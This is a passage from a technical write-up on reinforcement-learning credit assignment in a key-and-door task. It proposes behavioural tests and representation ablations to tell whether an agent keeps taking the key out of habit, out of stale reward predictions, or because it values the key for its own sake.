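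Temporal value transport and synthetic returns reward the agent for picking up the key as well as for getting the prize. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else, and these methods create such a mixture automatically. The added reward does no harm as long as the key opens the door, but it can remain after the key stops being useful.

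### Tests that could tell them apart

Suau ran two tests of this kind. One started the agent somewhere unusual without the key, and the other changed what the agent saw about the key while keeping its location the same. The designs below are proposals for applying the same approach to the three-phase task.

In one test, the agent begins phase 1 with a key, and another lies in the room. A display must show the agent that it already has a key, because otherwise taking the second is sensible under every hypothesis. The display should disappear before the apple phase so that it does not reveal the key during that phase. Taking the second key should carry a small penalty, and the room should also contain an unfamiliar object with the same penalty. An agent that takes both probably has a general tendency to touch things. One that takes only the second key is more likely to have a key-taking habit,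 although it might also have failed to understand the unfamiliar display.

The result of **removing the reward at the door** depends on whether the agent can still learn. *Two Notions of a Goal* (2025) makes the general point that an agent whose training has ended continues to choose actions but no longer changes what it pursues. Without a signal that the prize is now worthless, such an agent will take the key under every hypothesis, so the test needs the signal described above. Raposo and colleagues' version with no reward for opening the door is a different test, because they trained agents on it from the start and opening the door still ended a series of penalties.

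If the prize disappears but learning continues, the credit method affects how long the agent keeps taking the key. If taking the key still costs half a point, the average update with full returns immediately starts to discourage it. With synthetic returns at $\alpha = 0.5$, the extra reward for the key starts at 2.5 points and exceeds the cost until the reward model has unlearned 80% of the key's contribution. With temporal value transport and a read weight of 0.8, the agent's predicted value at the door has to fall from 5 to about 0.7 before the average update discourages taking the key. An agent could keep taking the key because its reward predictions are out of date, even if it has no lasting desire for keys. Without the half-point cost, even full returns would give it no systematic reason to stop.

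**Ablate the representation of the key.** To *ablate* part of a network is to remove it and see what changes. An experimenter could record the agent's state summaries at matched moments with and without the key, and take the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents the key. If $u$ is that direction scaled to length 1, and $\bar z$ is the midpoint between the averages, the ablated summary is

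$$z' = z - \bigl((z - \bar z) \cdot u\bigr)\,u$$

The effect of removing the key direction should depend on where the experimenter removes it. Removing it from the policy's input in phase 1 should stop a trained agent from approaching the key if its policy uses that information. Removing it only from the value function's input should leave a trained agent's behaviour unchanged. Removing it from the memory records at the door should make the predicted value less accurate, but the agent should still walk to the door, since that is the right move whether or not it has the key.

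Making the same change to the memory records during training should stop temporal value transport from teaching the agent to take the key, because the value sent back would no longer depend on whether the agent had the key. A control should remove a random direction of equal length, and the apple score should stay the same. Otherwise, the ablation may simply have damaged the agent's vision or movement.
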